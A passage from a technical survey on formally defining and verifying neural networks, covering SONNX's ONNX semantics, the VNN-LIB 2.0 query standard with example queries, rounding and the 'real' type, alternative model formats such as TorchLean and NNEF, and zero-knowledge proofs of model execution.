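Defining a model requires a precise meaning for its graph as well as its operators. A companion paper for the OVERLAY 2026 workshop formalises ONNX graphs with the same two levels. At the abstract level, a node is ready when all its inputs are available, and any ready node may run next.

For example, the worked network can have a separate branch for each ReLU:

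```
a  = x1 - x2
b  = x1 + x2 - 1
h1 = ReLU(a)
h2 = ReLU(b)
y  = h1 + h2
```

If each line is one node, a must come before h1 and b before h2, but the two branches can interleave. This leaves six possible orders for the first four nodes, followed by y. All six give the same output if no operator is random. Each name receives a value only once and operators have no side effects, so running one ready node cannot change another node's inputs.

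The concrete version is a program that has to choose an order. Critical Software reports that the researchers proved it deterministic (the same input always gives the same result) and correct with respect to the abstract version. They also developed methods for proving statements that hold throughout a run. One such statement could be that every value computed so far is the value the graph defines for that name.

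Real runtimes rearrange nodes and run some of them in parallel, and they can still follow the specification because the abstract version leaves the order of nodes open. This freedom applies only to whole nodes. It does not determine how a runtime orders the additions inside one matrix product, which caused most of the rounding differences in earlier sections.

### What the proofs depend on

A user of the extracted code still has to trust several things.

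| Component | What a mistake there could do |
|---|---|
| Written description | Define a different operator from the one that ONNX's developers intended |
| Abstract specification | Depart from the written description, which no tool can check because it is prose |
| Why3 and the solvers | Accept a proof that is wrong |
| Translation from Why3 to C | Produce C code that differs from the proved program |
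| C compiler | Change the arithmetic, for example with fused multiply-adds |

Students at the University of Minho have started to check the translation to C. According to slides from HASLab, the university's software laboratory, they took the C code that Why3 generated for two operators and proved it correct again with Frama-C, which analyses C directly. The operators were Where, which chooses between two tensors element by element, and Clip, which limits numbers to a range. They also showed that the output of Where always satisfies the conditions that Clip places on its input. They postponed work on larger operators, such as Add and MatMul, and on code that allocates memory while it runs. The goals in later HASLab slides include a correct MatMul and the chain of operators in LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s.

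Changes to ONNX are another concern. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 149 additions and 217 updates to operators across 18 opsets, and there have been ten more opsets since. These changes have a limited effect on SONNX because a specification of Conv from opset 22 remains valid for files that use that version, and many updates only add number types. The group still has to keep up with the versions that exporters write and with clarifications that ONNX makes without a new version number.

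Like SONNX, *TorchLean* (2026) attempts to provide a formal foundation. It defines neural networks in the proof assistant Lean and aims to connect model code, imported graphs and verifiers' certificates through one shared meaning. If both projects formalise the same operators independently, comparing their definitions could reveal mistakes in either.

### A reference for testing faster software

None of this proves anything about the software that most people use to run models. ONNX Runtime and the code for graphics processors are separate, heavily optimised programs that may compute something different from the SONNX reference. If a company proves a property from the specification and then deploys the model on a fast runtime, the deployed model may still not have that property.

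Critical Software replies that the reference implementation can serve as a trusted oracle, a program that supplies the right answers for tests. That would improve on current practice. When two runtimes disagree about the extra cell in AveragePool, a tester could consult a definition and a program proved to follow it, instead of counting how many frameworks give each result. Verifier developers could test their importers this way too. They could also use the abstract specification to prove that their bounds on an operator's output are correct, which testing cannot do.

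The oracle works best for integers, because the tester can require identical outputs as long as the profile defines overflow. For floating-point numbers, the tester has to choose a tolerance, which causes the same difficulties as in VNN-COMP's scoring.

A company could avoid the comparison for a small network on an aircraft by running the extracted C code directly. IRT Saint Exupéry planned to work with CEA and ONERA to integrate the generated code into AIDge, an environment for running networks. Code written to be easier to prove correct is likely to be slower than an optimised runtime. That may not matter for a model as small as the helicopter weight estimator, although the estimator would still need a verified LSTM.

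## VNN-LIB 2.0: defining queries without fixing the model format, 2025 to 2026

A verifier reads two files, the model and the query that states the property. SONNX is trying to give the model format an exact meaning, which the query format, VNN-LIB, also lacked until recently. In July 2025, Daggitt circulated a draft of VNN-LIB 2.0 in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*. Ann Roy and Allen Antony, two master's students at the University of Western Australia, had worked on it with help from the Italian team behind version 1.0. The final standard came out on December 14, 2025. The paper *VNN-LIB 2.0*, by Roy, Antony, Gimelli and Daggitt, explained the theory behind it in May 2026.

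### What was wrong with version 1.0

Roy and colleagues find four defects in version 1.0. The first is that it has no formal syntax, so each tool's developers wrote their own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different languages. The documentation of the Python package *vnnlib* describes what the package can read by comparing it with an example parser from VNN-COMP, because there was no grammar to refer to.

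A 1.0 query can also describe only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor. It has no type system, so its author can't specify which kind of number the verifier should use. Version 1.0 files declare their variables as Real, but that syntax was borrowed from SMT-LIB, and there was no rule on whether the verifier had to treat the network's numbers as real numbers too.

Finally, version 1.0 has no semantics, that is, no rule that turns a query and a model into one definite mathematical problem. Without such a rule, nobody can prove that a verifier solves the right problem, that a tool generates the right query, or that a simplified query is equivalent to the original. This also undermines proof certificates, because a certificate has to prove a definite statement.

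### Verifying a file that nobody deploys

Users worked around the one-network limit by merging several networks into a single ONNX file. For example, to prove that a retrained network's output stays within 0.1 of the old version's, a user could merge the two into a third network that outputs the difference between their results. CAISAR automates this kind of merging.

But the product never runs the merged file, so a proof about that file applies to the deployed networks only if the merging program copied both of them correctly. For instance, both original files may call their first weight matrix W1, but a graph can't contain two tensors with the same name. If the program resolved every such clash by keeping the old network's weights, both halves of the merged file would compute the same function, and the verifier would prove that retraining had not changed the output, even if it had.

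Merging can also slow the verifier down. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) point out in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* that the verifier receives only one large graph, so it can no longer share information between two copies of the same network.

### The difference from SMT-LIB

VNN-LIB could not simply copy SMT-LIB's formal syntax, types and semantics. An SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem. For example, the formulas that ONNX2SMT writes for the worked network define every intermediate value, so a solver needs no other file. A VNN-LIB query, by contrast, describes only the property and leaves the network in a separate ONNX file.

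Roy and colleagues defend this separation because it lets the verifier read the same file the product runs, instead of a re-encoded copy. The drawback is that the meaning of every query depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics and keeps changing.

VNN-LIB also allows only variables that stand for a network's own tensors, whereas an SMT-LIB query can declare any number of other variables. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a property about two quantities, a0 and a1, where the network receives x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1. An SMT-LIB query can declare all four variables, but a VNN-LIB user first has to work out that a0 = (x0 + x1)/2 and a1 = (x0 − x1)/2, and then state the property in terms of x0 and x1.

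For a digit image with 784 inputs, solving such equations by the standard method can take on the order of 784³ steps, or about 480 million. Daggitt and colleagues wrote a compiler that avoids most of this work. On a set of representative properties, its running time grew only linearly with the number of inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 relies on tools like this compiler to handle what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, the difference between the quantities a user cares about and the numbers a network receives.

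### What a model format has to define

Roy and colleagues listed everything about a model format that a query's meaning depends on, so that they could define queries without first defining ONNX. A network theory is this list with every entry filled in for one format.

| Kind | What the format must define | In the worked network |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The element types, or kinds of number | float32 |
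| Syntax | How to represent a tensor | The stored record for W1 |
| Syntax | How to represent a model | The .onnx file |
| Syntax | How to refer to a node's output | The name h |
| Syntax | Which node outputs are the model's final outputs | y |
| Typing | Whether a numeral belongs to an element type | 1.5 is a float32 but not an int32 |
| Typing | The element type and shape of a tensor | W1 is a float32 tensor of shape [2, 2] |
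| Typing | The types of a model's inputs and outputs | Input float32 [1, 2], output float32 [1, 1] |
| Typing | The type of a node's output | h is a float32 tensor of shape [1, 2] |
| Typing | When two models are isomorphic | Same graph, different weights |
| Meaning | The set of numbers in each element type | All 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| Meaning | The mathematical tensor that a stored tensor represents | W1 as a matrix |
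| Meaning | The function from the model's inputs to any node's output | For y, the formula h1 + h2 |
| Meaning | Arithmetic and comparisons on tensors | What + and ≤ do to two float32 numbers |

The definition of a query builds on these entries. It starts from a set of models, one for each network that the query declares, and a candidate tensor for each declared input. The candidate tensors give the input variables their values. The function that each model denotes then gives the output variables theirs. With every variable known, the theory's arithmetic and comparisons determine whether each assertion is true. For a set of models M, the query is satisfiable if

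there exist input tensors X such that every assertion is true for X and the outputs of M on X.

In the example network, the candidate x1 = 1, x2 = 0.2 gives y = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so it does not satisfy an assertion that y is greater than 1.5.

The definition doesn't include Gemm, Conv or any other operator, because a single entry, the function that a model denotes, covers them all. If ONNX adds an operator or a number type, somebody has to update the theory, but the VNN-LIB standard can stay the same. Someone could also write a theory for PyTorch's own model files, although the standard assumes ONNX in practice.

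### A complete query

In the grammar that *VNN-LIB 2.0* gives, the question of whether the worked network's output can exceed 1.5 looks like this:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 1.5))
```

X[0,1] is x2, the element in row 0, column 1 of the input. Writing out the full position removes version 1.0's ambiguity about how to number the elements of an image.

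The query is satisfiable if some x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 make y greater than 1.5. If it is unsatisfiable, y is at most 1.5 for every permitted input, which is the property to prove. The case split in the first section showed that y never exceeds 1, so the correct answer is "unsat".

With float32 in place of real, the last step of this argument can fail, because floating-point operations such as 0/0 produce "not a number" (NaN). Under the usual rules, NaN > 1.5 and NaN ≤ 1.5 are both false, so if a network outputs NaN for some input, the query could be unsatisfiable even though the output is not always at most 1.5. The network in this example can't produce NaN from these inputs. For a network that might, the query's author can add the case Y[0,0] != Y[0,0], which is true only for NaN.

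The name f links the declaration to a model file when the user starts the verifier. Inputs and outputs match by position, and the query doesn't contain the names of the tensors in the ONNX graph, so a team can export the model again, or replace the three-node version with the five-node one, without editing the query. But if a new export swapped two inputs with the same type and shape, the type checker would accept the file, and the bounds would apply to the wrong inputs.

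The type checker also requires both sides of a comparison to have the same type, so a query can't compare a 16-bit floating-point output with a 32-bit one, even though the 16-bit value could be converted exactly. It rejects comparisons without variables, such as 0.0 <= 1.0, because only variables determine the type of an expression.

An assertion can relate outputs to inputs, so the aircraft-taxiing benchmark no longer needs a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output. But assertions can use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the power-grid benchmark still needs its sines and cosines built into the network. Queries also can't combine "for every" with "there exists", which rules out properties such as "for every obstacle there is a steering angle that the network rates as safe".

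### Several networks in one query

The next query checks whether raising x1 can ever lower the worked network's output. This requires two runs of the same network.

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
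(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

The assertions describe two inputs with the same x2, where the second has an equal or larger x1 but gives a smaller output. Both ReLUs receive a larger number when x1 rises, so no such pair exists and the answer is "unsat".

The line equal-to f means that both declarations use the same model file, so the verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other. Two files that only compute the same function don't qualify. The alternative, isomorphic-to, is for models with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Their number types may also differ. A declaration can't refer to another that itself contains equal-to or isomorphic-to, which rules out circular references.

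The three-node and five-node versions of the worked network have different graphs, so a query that compares them would normally use two independent declarations. It could assert that the inputs are equal and the outputs differ by more than δ. An answer of "unsat" would prove that equal inputs never produce outputs that far apart. Users no longer have to build a merged file for this check. A verifier may still merge the graphs internally, but then its developers have to get the merge right once, instead of every user having to.

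Queries can also refer to tensors inside a network. Adding this line to the declaration of f in the first query gives access to the outputs of the two ReLUs:

```
(declare-hidden H real [1,2] "h")
```

The author could then ask whether both ReLUs can exceed 0.5 at once by asserting H[0,0] > 0.5 and H[0,1] > 0.5. They can't, because when both are active their sum is 2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1.

Queries don't depend on names in the ONNX file, except when they refer to hidden tensors. The five-node version has a tensor u, which holds the matrix product before the bias is added. The three-node version has no such tensor, so a query about u fails if an optimiser merges the multiplication and addition nodes. Even if the tensor remains, a new export may rename it.

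### Permission to ignore rounding

In these queries, the type `real`, which is not an ONNX type, lets the verifier treat the model as a function over the real numbers, although the deployed program rounds. A query that uses `real` must use it for every tensor.

To define such queries, Roy and colleagues construct a second network theory from the first. The second theory keeps the same model files and node names, but it has only one element type and takes each model's function from a real-valued definition of the operators. The model's number types then don't matter, as long as the shapes match. A real-valued query leaves out rounding error and, if the model adds 8-bit integers, overflow as well.

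Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be unsound for the running program. They argue that many existing verifiers already reason this way, and that declaring them all non-compliant would be equally undesirable. The type makes the assumption visible in the query and gives developers time to move towards floating-point verification.

The "real" type calls for some caution. The person who writes "real" may not be the one who relies on the proof, and an engineer who sees only "unsat" gets no warning that the proof assumes real arithmetic. The type doesn't include a bound on rounding error, such as the ones Murray's method calculates. It also suits most current verifiers, so benchmark authors have a good reason to choose it and developers have little reason to support anything else.

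The choice of type can change a query's answer. For example, a query about the worked network might fix x1 = 1, let x2 range from 0 to 1, and assert that y is less than 1.

| Element type | Input to the second ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| real | x1 + x2 − 1 | unsat |
| float32 | (x1 + x2) − 1 | sat, for example x2 = 0.00000005 |
| float32 | x1 + (x2 − 1) | unsat |

Rounding occurs in the last row too, but the two ReLU outputs still add up to 1 because the second is always exactly 1 minus the first.

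An explicit assumption is still better than version 1.0's practice, where every file declared Real variables whether or not anyone had considered rounding. But a company that deploys the program in the second row would have a correct proof that a property holds over the real numbers, even though its program violates that property.

VNN-COMP has a related difficulty because it checks counterexamples by running ONNX Runtime, which rounds its results. If a query is about the real-valued network, the check computes a different function from the one the query describes. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the runtime's output need not match the real-valued interpretation that many verifiers assume.

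### The part that ONNX still has to supply

Roy and colleagues argue that VNN-LIB can have a rigorous semantics even though ONNX lacks a formal one. This is true in the sense that VNN-LIB's rules are complete once somebody supplies a network theory. But a verifier's answer is about a particular file, so its meaning depends on the function that file denotes. When the paper appeared, no ONNX opset had a formal semantics to define that function, and SONNX was still writing one for part of ONNX.

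The missing definition would be short for some networks. A network theory defines which files count as models, so it could allow only graphs made of Gemm and Relu, such as the worked network. Both operators have simple formulas, so a real-valued theory for these graphs might fit on a page.

Other operators are ambiguous even over the real numbers. The AveragePool example in the previous section, which averages the row 1, 2, 3, 4, could give either 7/3 or 3.5 as its second output, depending on how the operator is interpreted. A query that fixes this input and asserts that the second output is greater than 3 is satisfiable only if that output is 3.5, but its syntax and types are correct either way.

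Floating-point numbers raise a problem with the design. The two float32 rows in the table above can come from the same query and the same ONNX file, because ONNX doesn't specify the order of additions. But a network theory has to assign each node's output a single function, so it would have to choose one order. Each runtime could have its own theory, but Roy and colleagues intend one theory per opset, and a verifier is supposed to read the opset from the model file. A theory covering every permitted order would have to describe a set of possible outputs, which the current definition doesn't allow.

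Another reason the opset number may not be enough is that ONNX can clarify an operator without issuing a new opset. The correct theory for opset 28 could then change while the number in the file stays the same.

The abstraction supports proofs that don't depend on what the models compute, even without a definition of ONNX. For example, it is possible to prove for any network theory that reversing the order of two assertions never changes a query's answer. Developers can reason in the same way about compilers and simplifiers that change only the query. This improves on version 1.0, which lacked the definition needed for such a proof.

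### Files with different opsets

Each opset has its own network theory, so a verifier should report an error if the user supplies model files with different opsets. This rule can reject harmless combinations. For example, Gemm has the same definition in opsets 13 and 28, but the verifier would have to reject a query comparing two networks that use only Gemm and Relu if one was exported for opset 13 and the other for opset 28.

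A company that wants to compare last year's network with this year's may therefore have to convert one of the files first. It would then be verifying a file it doesn't deploy, which support for several networks was meant to prevent. Roy and colleagues report discussions about relaxing the rule for compatible opsets.

### A machine-checked standard and a shared parser

The team also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. Agda rejects definitions that are incomplete or inconsistently typed, so it can expose gaps that a reader of ordinary prose would miss. The Agda version can serve as a basis for proofs about verifiers and other tools, but it can't show that a network theory matches ONNX, because that would require a formal definition of ONNX.

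Most developers will use the C++ parser instead, or its Python and Julia versions. According to the July 2025 announcement, the parser is extracted automatically from the grammar, which makes it less likely to differ from the standard. The library also checks types. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, reported that the parsers were between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. He wrote that to upgrade a verifier, a developer has to add the library, change the code that reads the property and support a new command-line interface. He also planned to send students to help teams upgrade.

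The new interface includes a command called "supports", which makes a verifier report its capabilities, so developers can add support for 2.0 in stages, for instance by declaring that their tool accepts only one network per query. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered verifier, runs the command and stores the result. Users can then search for a tool that handles, say, polynomial arithmetic and the Conv operator, instead of comparing the operator lists in each tool's documentation. The entries are the developers' own claims, however, so a verifier that lists Conv may still implement it incorrectly.

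### Which verifiers have adopted it

VNN-COMP 2026 was the first large test, seven months after the release. Ladner and colleagues call the new format "widely adopted".

Four benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, they cover non-linear constraints, pairs of isomorphic networks, monotonicity and networks with several kinds of input. None of the names suggests a test of hidden tensors. According to the scores, at least five of the 13 tools solved instances from these benchmarks: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA and NNV. PyRAT's developers had extended its methods to track relations between several inputs and networks.

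Other tools do not fully support version 2.0. SobolBox still reads only version 1.0. Agate accepts 2.0 but uses its own parser, which could not handle strict inequalities such as the > in the last line of the first query above. Tool-specific parsers like this caused the incompatibilities in version 1.0, and a formal grammar prevents such incompatibilities only if developers implement all of it.

The competition's organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year and run every tool through the standard command-line interface. Competing verifiers would then have to read 2.0 directly, though they could still reject queries that use features they don't support.

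## Formats that could stand in for ONNX, 2017 to 2026

VNN-LIB 2.0 works with any model format once someone writes a network theory for it, so verifiers could in principle move to a better-defined format than ONNX. Valot and colleagues name four other exchange formats: TensorFlow Lite, NNEF, StableHLO and OpenVINO. They still chose ONNX for their helicopter models because the machine-learning and embedded fields already use it widely.

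The table compares ONNX with two of these formats, with the graphs that PyTorch exports, and with TorchLean, a research system that defines networks in the proof assistant Lean.

| Format | Who controls it | What defines its operators | Reference program | How models get into it | Verifiers that read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX | A Linux Foundation project with an elected committee | Mostly prose and examples | A Python program | Exporters for the main frameworks | Almost all |
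| NNEF | Khronos, an industry consortium | A written specification | An interpreter in Khronos' tools | Converters, including one for ONNX | None of the main ones |
| StableHLO | OpenXLA, a compiler project | Formulas and constraints | An interpreter | Export from JAX, converters for others | None of the main ones |
| PyTorch's exported graph | PyTorch | PyTorch's own behaviour | PyTorch | torch.export | TorchLean, through an import script |
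| TorchLean's graph | A university research group | Definitions in Lean | The same definitions, which Lean can run | Scripts for PyTorch and ONNX | TorchLean's own checker |

### NNEF and its use in avionics

The Khronos Group, a consortium of hardware and software companies, released version 1.0 of the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) after an industry review of a provisional draft. NNEF is unrelated to Reluplex's NNET files. Khronos (2018) presented it as a way for hardware makers to deploy trained networks on small devices, so NNEF, like ONNX, was meant for deployment. A year later Khronos released new and improved converters for TensorFlow Lite and ONNX (Architosh, *Khronos Group Releases new NNEF Converters, Extensions and Model Zoo*, 2019).

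NNEF changes slowly. Khronos lists five small revisions since version 1.0, the latest from February 2022, and is developing version 2.0 in public. ONNX's opset number has risen by more than ten since then. A stable format suits certification because an importer written once stays correct, but infrequent revisions have given Khronos fewer chances to add the operators that newer networks need. The *NNEF Specification* labels explanatory text as "informative", which helps engineers separate it from the binding rules.

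*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, a paper by avionics researchers, extends NNEF to describe a model that runs across several processor cores. In the paper's example network, one core could compute h1 and another h2, but neither may compute y until both results are ready. The generated code enforces this order with barriers, points where a core waits for the others' data. Engineers can trace each part of the parallel program back to the description, and the program runs faster than a sequential version.

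The researchers next worked on a profile of ONNX rather than NNEF, and that work led to SONNX. Pagetti, who co-wrote the NNEF paper, also co-wrote the helicopter study, in which the team chose ONNX because it was widely used. The field's most serious trial of NNEF therefore ended with a move to ONNX, which is less precise but more popular.

### StableHLO, MLIR and PyTorch's own graphs

StableHLO is a set of operators for passing models from frameworks such as JAX to compilers. It uses MLIR, a toolkit for building intermediate representations. MLIR supplies the structure of a graph but leaves the meaning of the operators to add-on vocabularies called dialects, so it is not itself a candidate to replace ONNX. StableHLO is one such dialect. The compiler ONNX-MLIR has another, which copies ONNX's operators along with any gaps in their definitions.

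StableHLO's specification defines its operators more strictly than ONNX's does, but it deliberately lets the implementation choose how to group the terms in a sum. A verifier that reasons over real numbers would benefit from the stricter definitions, while a floating-point verifier would have the same difficulty with sums as it has with ONNX. VNN-COMP supplies its networks only as ONNX files, so verifier teams have had little reason to write a StableHLO importer.

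A verifier could also read the graph that torch.export produces before PyTorch converts it to ONNX. This graph uses operators from PyTorch's internal tensor library, which PyTorch can break down into a smaller core set. Skipping ONNX would avoid the step that replaces a framework's operators with ONNX's, where most of the exporter bugs in Jajal and colleagues' sample occurred. But PyTorch's code determines what these operators do, so the format depends on a single framework. A proof about such a graph also would not cover a product that runs the ONNX version.

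### Giving the graph a meaning in Lean

Each node in a TorchLean graph carries an operator name, and Lean contains a mathematical definition for each name. These definitions, applied to the nodes in order, determine the function that the whole graph computes. Lean can interpret the same graph with exact reals for theorems, 32-bit floating point for execution, and intervals for bounds.

A tensor's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects operations whose shapes don't fit, and broadcasting must be explicit. These rules would expose the keepdims mistake from the section on converters, but not the transB mistake, which leaves every shape unchanged.

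A definition that Lean can run has to add numbers in some order, so each graph in TorchLean has exactly one 32-bit result, whereas ONNX allows several. The user has to state, as a separate assumption, that a graphics processor gives the same result, and specify the order of additions, the rounding rule and any fused operations.

*TorchLean* distinguishes between what its developers proved, what a program checks each time, and what users have to assume.

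| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The function that a graph computes | Defined in Lean |
| Translation of a TorchLean program into a graph | Proved for a simple class of programs |
| Gradients from backpropagation | Proved over the reals, operator by operator |
| Interval bounds | Proved for a selected set of operators |
| Agreement between Lean's 32-bit model and "calculate exactly, then round" | Proved for basic arithmetic without overflow or NaN |
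| Bounds supplied by another verifier | Checked by a Lean program |
| Translation from ONNX | Done by a Python script, without a proof |
| Agreement with real hardware | Assumed |

The gradient proofs cover addition, matrix multiplication, convolution, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and layer normalisation, among others, but not pooling. The proofs for ReLU, logarithms and square roots exclude points where the function has no derivative, such as 0 for ReLU. Gradient proofs matter for training and for properties that involve derivatives. For ordinary properties about outputs, the proofs about bounds matter more, but they cover fewer operators.

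The main theorem about bounds states that if every input lies in its interval, the value at every node lies in the interval computed for that node. The proof goes through the graph's list of nodes in order. Each operator's rule gives a correct interval when the intervals of its inputs are correct, and those inputs always come earlier in the list.

An outside program can also supply the intervals. Lean then recalculates each one from the intervals before it and compares the two. In the worked network, h1 lies between 0 and 1. Lean accepts a certificate that gives 1.2 as the upper limit, because a looser limit is still true, but rejects one that gives 0.9. α,β-CROWN's library has separate code for an operator's outputs and its bounds, whereas TorchLean's proofs tie both calculations to one definition.

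### How far TorchLean gets in practice

TorchLean's developers tested it on 30 properties of a small digit classifier, supplied as ONNX and VNN-LIB files. Interval bounds proved none of them, and the straight-line method from the first section proved 6. An outside program that optimises those lines reported proving 13, but such results count as TorchLean proofs only after Lean replays them.

Even the six successes depend on more than Lean's proof checker. Lean ran these tests in ordinary 64-bit floating point, which the checker cannot verify, so the proof does not cover rounding in the tests. The proof also does not cover the Python script that translated the ONNX file.

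Running exact floating-point semantics is also slow. In an experiment on a neural controller, one small refinement step took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with Lean's bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long. That is tolerable in a reference for testing faster programs, but not for training or routine use.

Other proof assistants have narrower models of networks. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, represent a network as a sequence of layers and prove that it equals a single piecewise affine function, which uses a different linear formula in each region of the input. For the worked network, these formulas are the four from the case split in the first section. They were also building a converter from ONNX, mostly inside Coq, with a proof of its core. They considered a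 general graph desirable but expected to keep the layered model because graphs complicate proofs. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that such projects have mostly developed separately from the verifiers that people use.

### One language for the model, the training and the property

Cordeiro and colleagues' own proposal goes further than a new file format. Their ideal is a single programming language for the training code, the network and the properties. It would be dependently typed, meaning that types can refer to values. A type could require a tensor to have shape [2, 2], or a function's output never to exceed 1.5, and the type checker would accept only programs that come with a proof that they meet such requirements.

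Such a language would rule out hidden assumptions about arithmetic. If a specification requires real numbers, a program that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers would fail the type checker, because floating-point addition is not associative. The specification's author would have to weaken it or describe the rounding. The program would also contain its own proof, so it would not need a separate proof certificate.

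The drawback is that every library has to meet the same standard. The program could not call a fast matrix library such as OpenBLAS unless somebody verified the library or generated equivalent code from the specification. Cordeiro and colleagues admit that existing frameworks have a large head start and that checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult.

They therefore suggest a more realistic short-term goal, which they call formal interfaces. Existing tools would stay, but each would come with a precise statement of what it accepts and guarantees, ideally with a certificate for each result. A compiler could then combine tools that meet the required specification. The idea comes from languages such as SPARK and Eiffel, in which programmers state what must be true before and after a function runs.

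Cordeiro and colleagues compare current tools with both proposals on five challenges. "Yes" means that an approach addresses the challenge at least partly.

| Approach | Exact semantics | Embedding gap | Implementation gap | Proof certificates | Support for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CAISAR | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Marabou | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
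| α,β-CROWN | No | No | No | No | No |
| One language (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal interfaces (proposed) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The more practical proposal's supporters acknowledge that it leaves the implementation gap open. This gap is the difference between the trained network and its ONNX translation, which a neutral format is supposed to eliminate. A precise contract for an exporter would help, but it would have to state what the exported file means, which again requires a definition of the format.

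### Vehicle, the nearest working example

Vehicle is a dependently typed language for specifications. Its compiler can turn one specification into queries for a verifier, a training objective, and definitions for the proof assistant Agda. For the property "y is at most 1.5", the training objective could add a penalty of y − 1.5 whenever y exceeds the limit. Training with this penalty makes the network more likely to satisfy the property but does not guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

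Vehicle's main strength is connecting a proof about a network to a proof about the system that contains it. Suppose the worked network controls a valve. The program divides a temperature by 100 to get x1, and multiplies y by 20 to get the valve's opening in percent. A safety argument could consist of three statements:

- The network's output y is at most 1.5.
- If y is at most 1.5, the valve opens by at most 30%.
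- If the valve opens by at most 30%, the tank never overflows.

Only the statement about y depends on the network's weights. The statements about the valve and the tank hold for any network that stays within the limit, so a team that retrains the network has to repeat only the verifier's part. But both rely on the statement about y, so a misread ONNX file would undermine the whole argument.

A Vehicle specification names the network and gives its type, for example a function from a 28 × 28 image to ten scores, but the network comes from a separate file. In Cordeiro and colleagues' example, the numbers have the type Rat, for exact rational numbers, so the specification ignores rounding. Vehicle therefore gives the property an exact meaning but does not replace ONNX as the description of the model. It also works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

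### Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly

People who buy access to a model may want evidence that the provider ran the promised model, which is another reason to define the model exactly. A zero-knowledge proof can supply this evidence while letting the provider keep the weights secret. The provider's computer produces a short proof along with the output, and the customer's computer checks it. Unlike a verifier's proof, this proof covers only one run on one input.

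*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes these proofs for ONNX models. The system uses ONNX because the main frameworks can export to it, and because each node reads and writes known tensors, which makes it easier to prove that the program used the right data. An older system, EZKL, also starts from ONNX.

Jolt Atlas supports about 20 operations, while ONNX has more than 180 operators. The supported operations include basic arithmetic, ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax, reshaping, sums and averages, as well as einsum, a general way to write products of tensors that covers matrix multiplication. They don't include convolution or pooling, so supporting most image classifiers would take further work.

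Jolt Atlas replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each value as an integer multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1/128, for instance, 0.5 becomes 64 and 0.00000005 becomes 0. Integer sums do not depend on the order of additions, so the network in the worked example gives exactly 1 for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.00000005 in any order, unlike in 32-bit floating point.

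For functions such as tanh, Jolt Atlas proves that each input-output pair appears in a table. To keep the tables small, it can first divide the input by a constant, usually 4, replacing tanh(x) with tanh(x/4). It does not adjust the network's weights to compensate, as the earlier method TeleSparse did, so it computes a different function.

Benno and colleagues consider the error insignificant in practice. They argue that the change has no effect where tanh is nearly flat, but this is true only if tanh is also nearly flat at x/4. For x = 4, tanh(x) is about 0.999 and tanh(x/4) is about 0.762. They also report that outputs differed by less than 55 units in tests. Presumably 128 units represent 1, which would allow a difference of up to 0.43. A single activation can differ by more. For x = 1, the original function gives about 0.762 and the replacement gives about 0.245, a gap of 66 units.

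A cryptographic proof and a verifier's proof for the same ONNX file can therefore be about different functions. A verifier could prove that tanh(x) is at least 0.7 when x = 1, and Jolt Atlas could then prove that a provider correctly computed 0.245 for that input. To combine the two guarantees, the verifier would have to analyse the fixed-point program, including its tables. This should be possible in principle, because integer arithmetic gives that program exactly one output for each input. ONNX's definitions would not be enough, because the file contains neither the tables nor the division by 4.

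### Large language models

Cryptographic proof systems can already handle small language models. On a MacBook with 16 GB of memory, Jolt Atlas took about 14 seconds to produce a proof for nanoGPT, a model with 250,000 parameters, and half a second to check it. EZKL's published time for producing such a proof is 237 seconds. For GPT-2, which has 125 million parameters, Jolt Atlas needed about 38 seconds. GPT-2, from 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it is a complete language model, and Jolt Atlas receives it as an ONNX graph.

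Property verification is much further behind. TorchLean can run GPT-style models and has an exact definition of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to each other. It also has a proof relating the definition of FlashAttention, a faster method, to ordinary attention. But its gradient theorems do not cover complete GPT models, and its test on ONNX files used only the digit classifier. The transformers in VNN-COMP are small image models.

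Another difficulty, besides the missing operators, is that TorchLean's graphs must be finite and cannot contain loops whose length depends on the data. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds each back in as input, often until it produces a token that means "stop". A user would therefore have to fix the length of the answer and copy the model's graph once for each token. Even for a short answer, the verifier would then have to handle a far larger network than the one that produces a single token.

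### Keeping ONNX or defining a small core

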